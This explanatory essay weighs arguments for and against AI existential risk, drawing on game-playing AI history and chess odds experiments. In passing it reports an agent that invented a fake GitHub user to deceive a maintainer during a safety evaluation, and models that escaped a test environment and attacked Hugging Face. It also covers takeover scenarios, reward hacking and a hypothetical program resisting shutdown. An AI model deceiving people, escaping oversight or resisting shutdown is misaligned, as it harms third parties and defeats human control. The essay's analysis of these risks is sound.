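# Why some experts doubt that AI poses an existential risk, and how expertise shapes views on AI danger

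## The claim that AI could end humanity, and who doubts it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it since at least the 2000s. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Sceptics in this debate think the existential risk is very low, though many still worry a lot about AI's other harms, such as biased automated decisions and lost jobs.

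Informed people disagree widely about whether AI could end humanity, and surveys of AI researchers also find a wide range of views. In October 2025 the news site The Conversation asked five academics in Australia whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no and two said yes, as reported in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Simon Coghlan, a digital ethicist who said no, saw little evidence that a superintelligence able to devastate the world was coming any time soon. Thirteen months later Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he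 called the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. These figures include takeovers that don't cause extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely, but not certain, that many people would die in a takeover.

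### The argument in five steps

The standard case for concern is a chain of claims, and writers cut the chain in different places. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six. Five steps are enough to keep the main disputes apart:

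1. AI systems become far more capable than people at things that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and they can plan towards goals.
2. Some of these systems have aims that differ from what people intended.
3. Such systems would gain from taking power, because power helps with almost any aim.
4. If they tried to take power, they could succeed.
5. People would fail to stop them in time.

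Carlsmith points to the limits of the brain as a reason to expect AI to become more capable. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Computers can escape most of these constraints. Cappelen and colleagues add that once AI reaches roughly human ability, it can help improve AI, so each advance speeds up the next. They also think AI at that level might be dangerous enough without any superintelligence.

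The worry about aims arises because developers train these systems by rewarding behaviour, and the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the overall argument, recounts some well-known cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when placed where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Greater intelligence would not necessarily fix this. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

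In practice, an AI system's success in gaining power is hard to separate from people's failure to stop it, because a system with strategic understanding could work against those trying to contain it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is difficult to clean up but does not actively spread. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's suggestion that a system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether a government crackdown was a response to rogue AI or an abuse of power. Christiano also gave a small real example, described in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). During a UK government safety evaluation, an agent running Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a second user to vouch for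 the request. The agent was working on a task the evaluators had set, so this was nowhere near a bid for power, but it does show deception arising as a means to an ordinary end.

Since every step has to hold, the probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

P(catastrophe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Someone who gives each of the five steps a probability of 80% gets a total of about 33%. At 50% a step the total is about 3%, and at 20% it is about 0.03%. Fairly ordinary differences of judgement, repeated over five steps, can therefore make an alarmed person's estimate a thousand times higher than a sceptic's. Carlsmith did this calculation in 2021 with six premises of his own and got roughly 5% by 2070. A year later he raised the figure to more than 10%. He described the original estimate as highly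 unstable.

Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity would survive. They count four ways: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, powerful AI turns out to have harmless goals, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. If each independently had a 50% chance of working, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%. To get the risk close to zero, a sceptic has to be very confident in at least one, or fairly confident in several. They acknowledge that this framing moves the burden of proof onto the sceptic. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has to explain how we will survive a danger until someone has shown that it is real.

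### Instrumental convergence

The claim that AI would gain from power rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro explains it with a chess program in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He reasons that a program with the goal of playing good chess can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to prevent that, even if nobody built in a wish to survive. The same reasoning applies to programs with other goals, such as curing cancer or running a business. It also applies to acquiring money, computing power and influence, which are useful for all of these goals.

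Real chess engines don't behave like the one in this example. An engine such as Stockfish searches through board positions, which don't include an off switch. Carlsmith therefore limits his argument to systems that plan using a reasonably accurate model of the world, including a model of what power over people would allow them to do.

Thorstad objects that the thesis treats several claims as one. Power may well help with a wide range of goals, but it is a further claim that intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and a much stronger one that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would not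 threaten humanity.

Defenders reply that a misaligned system might lack exactly the scruples Thorstad has. The argument then depends mainly on its second step, how badly training can go wrong. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the thesis partial formal support, but the bias it identifies is much weaker than a drive to take over the world. Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires, and found that rational choice still biases them towards options that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have.

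### Where sceptics leave the argument

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) examined whether sceptics and worriers differ over facts, predictions or values. They used language models to extract each guest's chain of reasoning from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show with many AI researchers among its guests. This gave 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, which they compared in opposing pairs to find the source of each disagreement. About two-thirds of the disagreements came from beliefs about causes or forecasts, roughly a fifth from beliefs about current facts, and only a ninth from values. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of any profession, but the result fits the five-step picture, since people mostly accept that extinction would be terrible and disagree about whether all five steps hold.

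Ten speakers in that study saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. This rejection of the first step was the most common optimistic story. Coghlan takes this view, and so does Aaron Snoswell, a researcher in AI accountability who told The Conversation in October 2025 that current systems match patterns in a brittle way that is incompatible with reasoned thought. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November 2026 Christiano could point to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. It is now hard to maintain that these systems cannot reason, though a sceptic can still doubt that skill at mathematics will carry over to everything else.

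Other sceptics accept that AI could become very capable but doubt the second and third steps, that it would have dangerous aims or seek power. Sceptics on the podcast often argued that AI has no drive to dominate because people design it, whereas evolution shaped animals. Thorstad makes the related point that language models understand human morality rather well. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this is evidence only about what a model writes when asked. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosts the Toronto lectures, points out that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended.

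Doubts about the fourth step concern the means. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen considers an engineered virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and raises the sceptic's objection that such a virus may be biologically impossible. He concedes that nobody knows whether it can exist, but thinks there is a considerable chance that it can, because viruses with each property separately already exist.

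Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and prominent sceptic, rejects the fifth step, among others. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and countermeasures to follow each advance, as they have with earlier technologies. Koçak and colleagues compare his reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

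Some people the press counts as doubters don't reject any of the steps. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that advanced AI could pose extreme risks but argues that society should deal with more urgent harms first. Someone could hold this view about priorities and still think the risk is fairly high.

AI could also cause a catastrophe without having aims of its own. Nielsen thinks the underlying danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether humans or machines use it, and that many people dismiss the whole risk because they find rogue AI implausible. The panel in The Conversation split three to two, partly because its members understood the question differently. Snoswell answered no and Shafiabady answered yes, warning that more capable AI could erode human control. But Snoswell and his fellow sceptic Sarah Bentley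 answered no partly because they thought any threat would come from human choices. Seyedali Mirjalili, a professor of AI, answered yes for almost the same reason, fearing that humans would use AI to destroy civilisation.

### Who counts as an expert

Several kinds of expertise bear on these steps, and hardly anyone has more than two. People who build AI know what current systems get wrong and how fast such failures have been disappearing. That helps them judge the first step, but building AI doesn't train them in epidemiology or in how governments behave in a crisis. Safety researchers study how systems acquire unintended aims and whether anyone can detect those aims. Many entered the field because they were already worried, so their average opinion partly reflects who joined. This selection effect can run the other way among people who choose to build AI because they expect it to go well.

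People who have mastered a field that AI has entered, such as chess or Go, know firsthand what it is like to face a stronger machine, though only within the rules of one game. Epidemiologists and weapons scientists understand how diseases and bombs kill, and why they usually leave survivors. Forecasters have a skill that applies across subjects. The best are calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

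Anyone from these groups who gives a single probability of doom is therefore combining knowledge of one or two steps with guesses about the rest. Nielsen describes a long exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, in which neither could prove his position. He concluded that their intuitions differed because their expertise and experience differed.

None of these groups has a track record of predicting extinction, which would require many forecasts that someone could later check. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it did. A few more years of survival would do little to show whose forecast was better. A forecaster who put the risk at 1% a year would give humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a decade, so ten years without extinction would be only weak evidence in favor of a forecaster who had said 0.01%.

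Experts' records on related questions are the best substitute for a record on this one, but they can mislead. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and added, "I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy was an expert, but in a different kind of explosive. One failure proves little about experts in general, and Nielsen grants that ignoring wild-sounding scenarios is usually sensible. His comparison with climate science is more useful. In the early twentieth century, Arrhenius and Ångström, both leading scientists, reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models only began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the simple-model stage.

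### What different kinds of evidence could show

Game programmers and champions watched AI overtake their own field, and their testimony can show how well they understood what was happening and whether they saw it coming. It can't tell us how likely extinction is. Experiments with game engines can measure how large a material advantage makes up for a given gap in skill, by removing pieces from the stronger side. This bears on whether a smarter opponent must win, but it is unclear how much the results apply to a world that lacks a game's fixed rules and equal access to the board.

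Theoretical arguments could in principle be more decisive than any experiment. A sound proof that machine intelligence must stop near the human level, or that people can always keep control, would defeat the argument, provided that the proof's assumptions held for real systems. Scenario studies test the argument's fourth step by having specialists assess whether a pathogen or a nuclear war could kill everyone. Finding a workable route would be strong evidence for that step, while finding none would strengthen the sceptic's case without ruling out a route that nobody has thought of.

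Surveys measure what a profession believes and how opinion varies within it. They don't directly show who is right, and their results depend on who responds. Forecasting tournaments can measure accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years, then test whether accurate forecasters are more or less worried about AI than everyone else. Research on expert judgement can measure how quickly accuracy declines when specialists leave their own subject, which nearly all of them must do to judge whether AI could end humanity.

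## What builders and champions of game programs have said

### Wiener and Samuel

Arguments over whether people could lose control of machines go back to the first game programs that learned from experience. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he used such programs to argue against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His main evidence came from checkers programs at IBM, including one that learned to beat its author, the engineer Arthur Samuel.

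A checkers program can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature of the position, such as the advantage in pieces or the freedom to move them, and each w is a weight, a number for how much that feature counts. The programmer fixes the weights in a rigid program, while a learning program changes them with experience. Wiener described a machine that stops from time to time to work out which weights would best have separated its wins from its losses, and then uses those weights when it resumes play.

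Samuel's paper, published in the *IBM Journal* in 1959, describes another method. The program scored a position directly, then scored it again by looking several moves ahead. If the direct score was +4 and the look-ahead score only +1, the direct score had been too high, so the program lowered the weights of the features that had raised it. One copy learned this way while playing against a second copy with fixed weights, and when the learner won, the second copy took on its weights. Samuel supplied the rules, a list of features that might matter and a fixed preference for having more pieces, but not the other weights or even whether each feature was good or bad. After eight to ten hours of play, the program was better at checkers than he was.

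Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours. He said the programs were clumsy in the endgame, because they used the same strategy throughout, and were only fair amateurs at chess. Friends of his in the field expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but Wiener wouldn't give a forecast because he was no chess expert. His friends were just barely right, as the chess machine Belle earned a US master's title in 1983.

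Wiener was less shy about the danger, which he thought came from speed combined with a badly stated purpose. A machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so they may find out too late that they should have switched it off, and the purpose they gave it may only imitate what they wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's more frightening example was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars of that kind to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

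Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer set. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

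Samuel's program certainly had no will, but Wiener's main argument doesn't depend on one, and the bottle factory has none either. It applies when a machine selects actions by how well they serve an objective, and people have stated that objective badly and can't step in quickly enough. Samuel's own term, "subsidiary intentions", describes how the trouble could start. Omohundro's imaginary chess program has such an intention, since it would resist being switched off.

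The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in fits Samuel's own program only loosely. He supplied the aim and the list of features, but the program learned the weights through play, and with them it judged positions better than he did. He could at least print the weights and see which features the program weighted most heavily. A modern neural network has billions of weights, and its programmers don't choose what each one stands for, so printing them reveals far less.

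Samuel's reply is stronger against another part of Wiener's article, in which Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and concluded that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. The comparison assumes that machines, like slaves, have interests of their own before anyone gives them orders. Wiener needed to show this, and it isn't true of a checkers program. Samuel could also have pointed out that his program, like Stockfish, dealt only with the board. That would have been a good answer in 1960, but it is weaker for programs that can run code, send messages and spend money.

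Samuel was no less critical of Wiener two decades later. P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works, had asked Samuel to comment on an older Wiener paper about automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) called the paper level-headed but complained that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought the fears had proved "largely unjustified" and regretted that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see this.

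Wiener had been calm in the early 1950s because he believed that computers would always be far simpler than brains. In the same comments, Samuel noted that the gap had since narrowed a great deal, and that computers had taken over information work that Wiener thought beyond them. In what seems to be an earlier draft, Samuel supposed that these developments would have made Wiener much more afraid. Twenty-one years without a disaster were also weak evidence against Wiener's warning, because it concerned fast machines that learn and act without supervision, and in 1981 hardly any such machines controlled anything important.

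### Kasparov

Garry Kasparov was world chess champion when he lost 3½–2½ to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, in New York in 1997. According to ChessBase's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026), this was the first time a machine had beaten a world champion in standard tournament play.

Garry Kasparov called Deep Blue "anything but intelligent" in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. It could examine 200 million positions a second, and brute force had turned out to be enough for chess once the hardware was fast enough. Kasparov had just published a book, *Deep Thinking*, in which he deliberately took the optimistic side against Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others who predicted that AI would take over. He told Cowen that AI was a challenge but "not the end of the world", and that it wasn't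 advancing fast enough to threaten anyone. But he also said that machines would eventually do better than people at everything people already know how to do.

Kasparov's experience is less reassuring than he found it. A machine with no understanding beat the best player in the world, so a lack of understanding doesn't stop a machine from winning. His account of playing one isn't very reassuring either. Human opponents grow complacent when they are ahead and desperate when they are behind, and a champion learns to use this. The machine felt no pressure and was unaffected by what had happened a move earlier. A slightly inaccurate fiftieth move could undo forty-nine good ones.

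Kasparov had better reason to think that Deep Blue revealed little about intelligence in general, because IBM had built it only for chess. But the next big advance came within months, in December 2017, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaZero. It learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, and learned Go and the Japanese game shogi the same way. Kasparov recognized the difference in a 2018 editorial for *Science*, where he wrote that most programs carry the priorities and prejudices of their programmers, whereas AlphaZero programs itself. This is quite close to Wiener's argument against Samuel.

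Garry Kasparov continued to see humans as the source of danger. They "still have the monopoly on evil", he told *Wired* in 2020. Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 he was still describing AI as an excellent tool, not a superintelligence that will replace people. That September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and a loud public argument followed. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) granted that AI carries serious risks but found predictions of the end of the world "light on specifics". He thinks social media reward people for being loud, and that well-meaning researchers may feel they have to make bombastic claims to get attention. He also stresses that authoritarian governments will keep developing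 AI even if free societies stop.

Kasparov offers one specific argument of his own, about biological weapons. He says that AI can't manufacture the necessary equipment by itself, just as a bomb recipe on the internet doesn't provide the ingredients, and that the authorities can watch for suspicious purchases. This is a real obstacle, and it could also hinder an AI system that tried to take power. But a system that could pay, persuade or deceive people would not have to do the manufacturing itself. Machines could also be dangerous even if people are, and Nielsen's worry about the power of superintelligence applies to both.

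Kasparov's record of predicting what machines would do is mixed. In a 2017 conversation, Cowen suggested to him that computer chess had advanced faster than Kasparov expected. Kasparov also said he had "no doubt" that a person working with several chess programs would beat the single strongest program, and few people in computer chess would bet on that now. His experience was also of one kind of contest, in which both sides start with the same pieces. Handicap matches can test how far a head start makes up for weaker play.

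### Togelius and *Elden Ring*

Julian Togelius, who has researched AI for games since the 2000s, is more dismissive than Kasparov. Togelius (2023), in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, wrote that "there is no credible existential threat from AI" and that fear of it comes from overactive imaginations. He had given his reasons that April in a blog post titled *Is Elden Ring an existential risk to humanity?*

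Togelius asks what makes other software more frightening than *Elden Ring*, a violent fantasy video game about the collapse of a civilisation. Millions of people have installed the game, which takes up about 50 gigabytes, and nobody understands all of it. It can read and write files on its owner's disk and communicate over the internet. Many of its characters would gladly kill everyone, yet nobody thinks the game will end the world.

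He considers several answers. One is that the other software is AI, but he regards AI as a label for a research field whose products have little in common. Another is that dangerous software would have goals, modify itself and spread. As far as he knew in 2023, AI systems did this only in senses that also applied to the video game *Elden Ring*, while computer viruses had been spreading and modifying themselves since the 1980s without causing much alarm. The remaining answer is that future systems would be "intelligent", and he objects to that word. For humans, intelligence is a statistical pattern in test scores that predicts some things about a person's life, and he thinks the word means very little outside that context. Some crows and jays seem to remember locations better than people do, and chimpanzees beat people at certain short-term memory tasks. The most powerful people alive are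 not the ones with the highest test scores, and he thinks a person who thought ten times faster, with ten times the long-term memory, could not take over the world, though they would do very well on an IQ test and probably be an excellent programmer.

Togelius concludes that people who predict doom usually observe that a system has one property, argue that a different property would be dangerous, and call both "intelligence". He says that without that word, they would have to explain which systems can improve themselves and by how much, which can trick people, which want anything, and why society would be so easy to destroy. He puts the burden of proof on them.

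The best reply is to accept the ban and make the argument anyway. In *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, Linch (2026) describes systems that will be "better than humans at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks". Researchers can list such tasks and test systems on each one without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity, like mass, an assumption Togelius rightly doubts. In another 2023 post he compared intelligence to funniness, arguing that if the best joke anyone has heard is a 10, it is hard to imagine one that scores 100. Perhaps some abilities have such a ceiling. But a machine would only need to be better than people at the tasks that bring power, and in chess the human champion turned out to be well below the ceiling.

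*Elden Ring* clearly differs from the systems people worry about, because nobody can give the game a new goal and have it plan and carry out the steps. A large, fast and well-coordinated organisation would be a better comparison for those systems than the sped-up genius, because software can run as thousands of copies at once. Organisations do sometimes take over countries.

Togelius's questions were fair in 2023, when systems called AI almost completely lacked the abilities he listed, but some of the answers have since changed. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) calls AI agents "in some senses, superhuman" at both coding and mathematics, though two years earlier they were mediocre at one and terrible at the other. An agent can now turn a research idea into a finished paper that is typically solid but rather boring and badly written. He expects agents to be much better at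 designing and running research projects next year, and better again the year after. An agent has also at least attempted to trick people, by inventing a second GitHub user during a British safety evaluation.

None of this has made him more worried about extinction. Six days before that post, he and five co-authors published *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi et al., 2026), which argues that any rational estimate of p(doom), the probability of an AI apocalypse, should be "minuscule". Their main reason is that nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they discuss as machines more intelligent than people. If humans don't know how to build such machines, they ask, why think that the machines humans build will know?

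Samuel's checkers program is a partial answer to the objection that we don't know how to build AI that can design better AI. Samuel didn't know how to play checkers better than he did, yet he wrote a program that learned to. Checkers has clear wins and losses, and general intelligence has no measure that simple, so the example doesn't prove that AI can design better AI. It does show that "we don't know how" is not enough to rule it out. Hattiangadi and colleagues also list possible bottlenecks in hardware, data and basic understanding, and conclude that the arrival of AGI is "highly uncertain". That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a minuscule estimate, which would need evidence that one of the bottlenecks will probably prevent AGI.

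Hattiangadi and colleagues also dispute press reports that OpenAI's models went rogue in July 2026, arguing that the models have no intentions in the human sense. OpenAI was testing the models on a set of hacking exercises when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By their account, OpenAI had trained the models to be persistent, removed many of the safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. When the models faced tasks that seemed impossible, they found another route. This was ordinary reward hacking, in which a system does a task in a way its designers did not intend, as even Roomba robot vacuum cleaners have done.

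This argument closely resembles Samuel's reply to Wiener and has the same weakness. It may well be right that OpenAI is to blame, but the models persisted until they had broken into someone else's systems, which nobody had told them to do. Wiener warned about this kind of failure without assuming that the machine meant any harm. A Roomba that games its reward is harmless because it can do so little, so the comparison helps the sceptic only if future AI systems also remain fairly weak.

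Part of the *Elden Ring* post still holds up. Some people argue that a system that is good at mathematics could also talk its way out of a laboratory, because both abilities are called intelligence, and this is a bad argument. Togelius's question about why society would be so easy to destroy also remains open, and better coding scores won't settle it. He worries most that people will hand over too much of their thinking to AI, leaving "very little room for human excellence", as quoted in NYU's *AGI's ETA*.

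### Turing, Good and Hassabis

Others with a similar background came to the opposite conclusion. Alan Turing designed a chess program with the economist David Champernowne in 1948, before any computer could run it, and later played a game with it by working out its moves on paper. In a lecture from about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that once machines began to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Samuel's main objection was that machines can only do what people tell them to. Turing had responded to that claim in 1950, ten years before Samuel made it, by saying that machines often took him by surprise.

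Togelius remembers Turing differently, as someone who gently mocked people who feared a takeover by computers. Turing did like to joke, so the lecture may not have been entirely serious. But in his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he instead teases people who refuse to believe in thinking machines because the consequences would be too dreadful. He suggests they need consolation more than an argument.

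I. J. Good was a statistician and a strong chess player who had worked under Turing on German naval codes during the war. His 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* introduced the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway progress that could follow once machines are better than people at designing machines. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought then that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*.

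Demis Hassabis has had much the same experience as both Kasparov and Togelius. He reached master strength at chess at 13, helped make the video game *Theme Park* as a teenager and later co-founded DeepMind, where he led the work that produced AlphaZero. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) introduces a video in which he describes how AI mastered chess and explains why he worries about it going rogue. In September 2026 he supported a call from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow down work on the most powerful models, according to *Герман Клименко* (2026), a report by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва.

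A sceptic can object that Hassabis has something to gain. Togelius suspects that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because regulation would hurt their competitors. That motive could explain some of what company heads say, but not the warnings of Wiener, Turing and Good, who had no AI company to protect. Samuel had an interest in the opposite view, since he worked for IBM when he assured the public that computers were safe.

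These seven people are not a representative sample of game programmers and champions. Journalists ask Kasparov about AI because he lost to Deep Blue, and writers quote Turing and Good partly because their remarks now look prophetic. Many grandmasters and game programmers have never published an opinion on the subject. Three of the seven are sceptics, but that proportion is not evidence of what most such people believe, or of whether working with game programs makes a person more or less worried. Finding out would require surveying a large group of them, along with similar people who had never done such work, ideally both before and after the first group started.

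The disagreements suggest that experience with game programs does little on its own to settle how dangerous AI is. Samuel and Turing both knew that a program could surprise its author, but Samuel also believed that machines can have no will, while Turing made a guess about how far machine thinking would go. Kasparov has spent much of his life opposing the government of Russia, which may be one reason he looks for the danger in people. Hassabis runs a laboratory where he can see models that the public cannot. Psychologists have directly studied the separate question of whether skill at chess improves a person's judgement of other subjects.

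## Experiments with game-playing engines

A weak chess player can beat a strong one if the strong player starts with enough pieces missing, a handicap known as giving odds. Engines now play far better than any human, so odds games are an easy way to test the claim that a much more intelligent AI would defeat us however large our initial advantage in people, money and weapons. This claim belongs to the fourth step of the argument for existential risk, that AI systems could take power if they tried.

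### Stockfish without its queen

Chess has a convenient scale for skill, the Elo rating. The gap between two ratings predicts the score between the players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, and a draw counts as half a point. A player 400 points behind should score 1/11, or about 9%, and a player 800 points behind should score about 1%.

In 2023 the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used the Elo formula to estimate his chance of beating the chess engine Stockfish 14. He put his own rating at about 1,100 and the engine's at 3,549. With a gap of 2,449 points, he could expect to win roughly one game in 10^(2,449/400), or about 1.3 million. The formula is crude for gaps this large, and he thought his real chance was even lower, similar to the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

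He then took away Stockfish's queen and won nine games out of ten, which luck can't explain. With two bishops missing instead, he won two games and lost two, but four games are too few to say much. With a rook missing, he lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one and needed another 30 or so to win one, a win rate of about 2%. He also tried a few games with only a knight missing and lost them all.

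The strategy that worked was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. Players usually count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. With Stockfish's queen gone, titotal started with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. If both sides then lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 points against 18, or 50% more. Equal trades increased his relative advantage and left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

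An extra rook helped titotal much less than two extra bishops did, though it is usually counted as worth only one point less. Rooks start in the corners and tend to become useful late in the game, so he had to play the opening on practically equal terms. By the time he could use the extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

Titotal wrote the post partly as a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because the amateur can't expect to win. Titotal points out that, by the same reasoning, Stockfish should obviously be able to beat him while playing without a queen. He thinks the result is most relevant to a rogue AI that people discover early, while it still depends on them for electricity and servers and the world's armies could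 combine against it. He writes that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". He also suggests that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a smarter rogue one if it had more resources.

A head start is more useful to a stronger player. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several chess engines, on the value of an extra knight. Kaufman estimates that it is worth around 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is about as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster. When Kaufman himself plays without a knight, he breaks even against players rated about 600 points below him. Between typical eight-year-olds, the knight might be worth 50 points. This is why titotal's father could often beat him without a queen when titotal was a child, but Stockfish can't beat him that way now. By analogy, armies and power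 switches would be of little use to a civilisation that couldn't agree on when to use them.

Ted Sanders (2023), in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, used arithmetic to reach a similar conclusion, that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". He put AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 Elo and, following Kaufman, the value of a pawn at about 200 points. He treated a queen as worth about ten pawns, so losing one should reduce AlphaZero to about 1,500. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2,500 would then score 99.7% against it.

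Both arguments rely on engines that had learned to play with a full set of pieces. Stockfish searches for the move that does best against the best possible reply. That works well in an even game, but when it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect play, so its search does little to favor the move a human would find hardest to answer. It also doesn't take into account that its opponent is an amateur who sometimes leaves pieces unprotected.

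### Engines trained to give odds

Volunteers soon built engines for this kind of game. They started from Leela Chess Zero, a free engine modelled on AlphaZero, and turned up a setting called contempt, which makes it play as though its opponent were weaker. This helped only up to a point. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the early queen-odds version at a rating of about 1,800 in rapid games on Lichess, a free chess website. Play got worse when more pieces were missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to play as if its missing bishops were still on the board, and left undefended the pawns that those bishops would have protected.

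The larger improvement came from further training. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, by a developer who goes by Marcogio9 (2024), describes how the team had the contempt version play knight-odds games against another engine that imitated strong human play, then trained Leela's network on those games. They gave the network examples of a side with fewer pieces facing an opponent who plays well but makes human mistakes. In an unofficial match at knight odds, with 15 minutes a player plus 10 seconds a move, the new network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. The best previous result against grandmasters in official matches of this kind was by another engine, Komodo Dragon, which had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10.

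The trained networks avoid even trades, so the plan that had worked for titotal fails against them. One chess forum member attributed their success to choosing moves that fool humans over the strongest moves. Kaufman (2025), who now helps run the odds bots, disagreed in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He argued that avoiding trades is right against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In his tests, the bots did far better than normal engines against programs trained on human games. He thought their advantage was probably smaller against traditional engines, but still clear. If he is right, Leela improved partly by learning to play better from behind, and only partly by learning to exploit human weaknesses.

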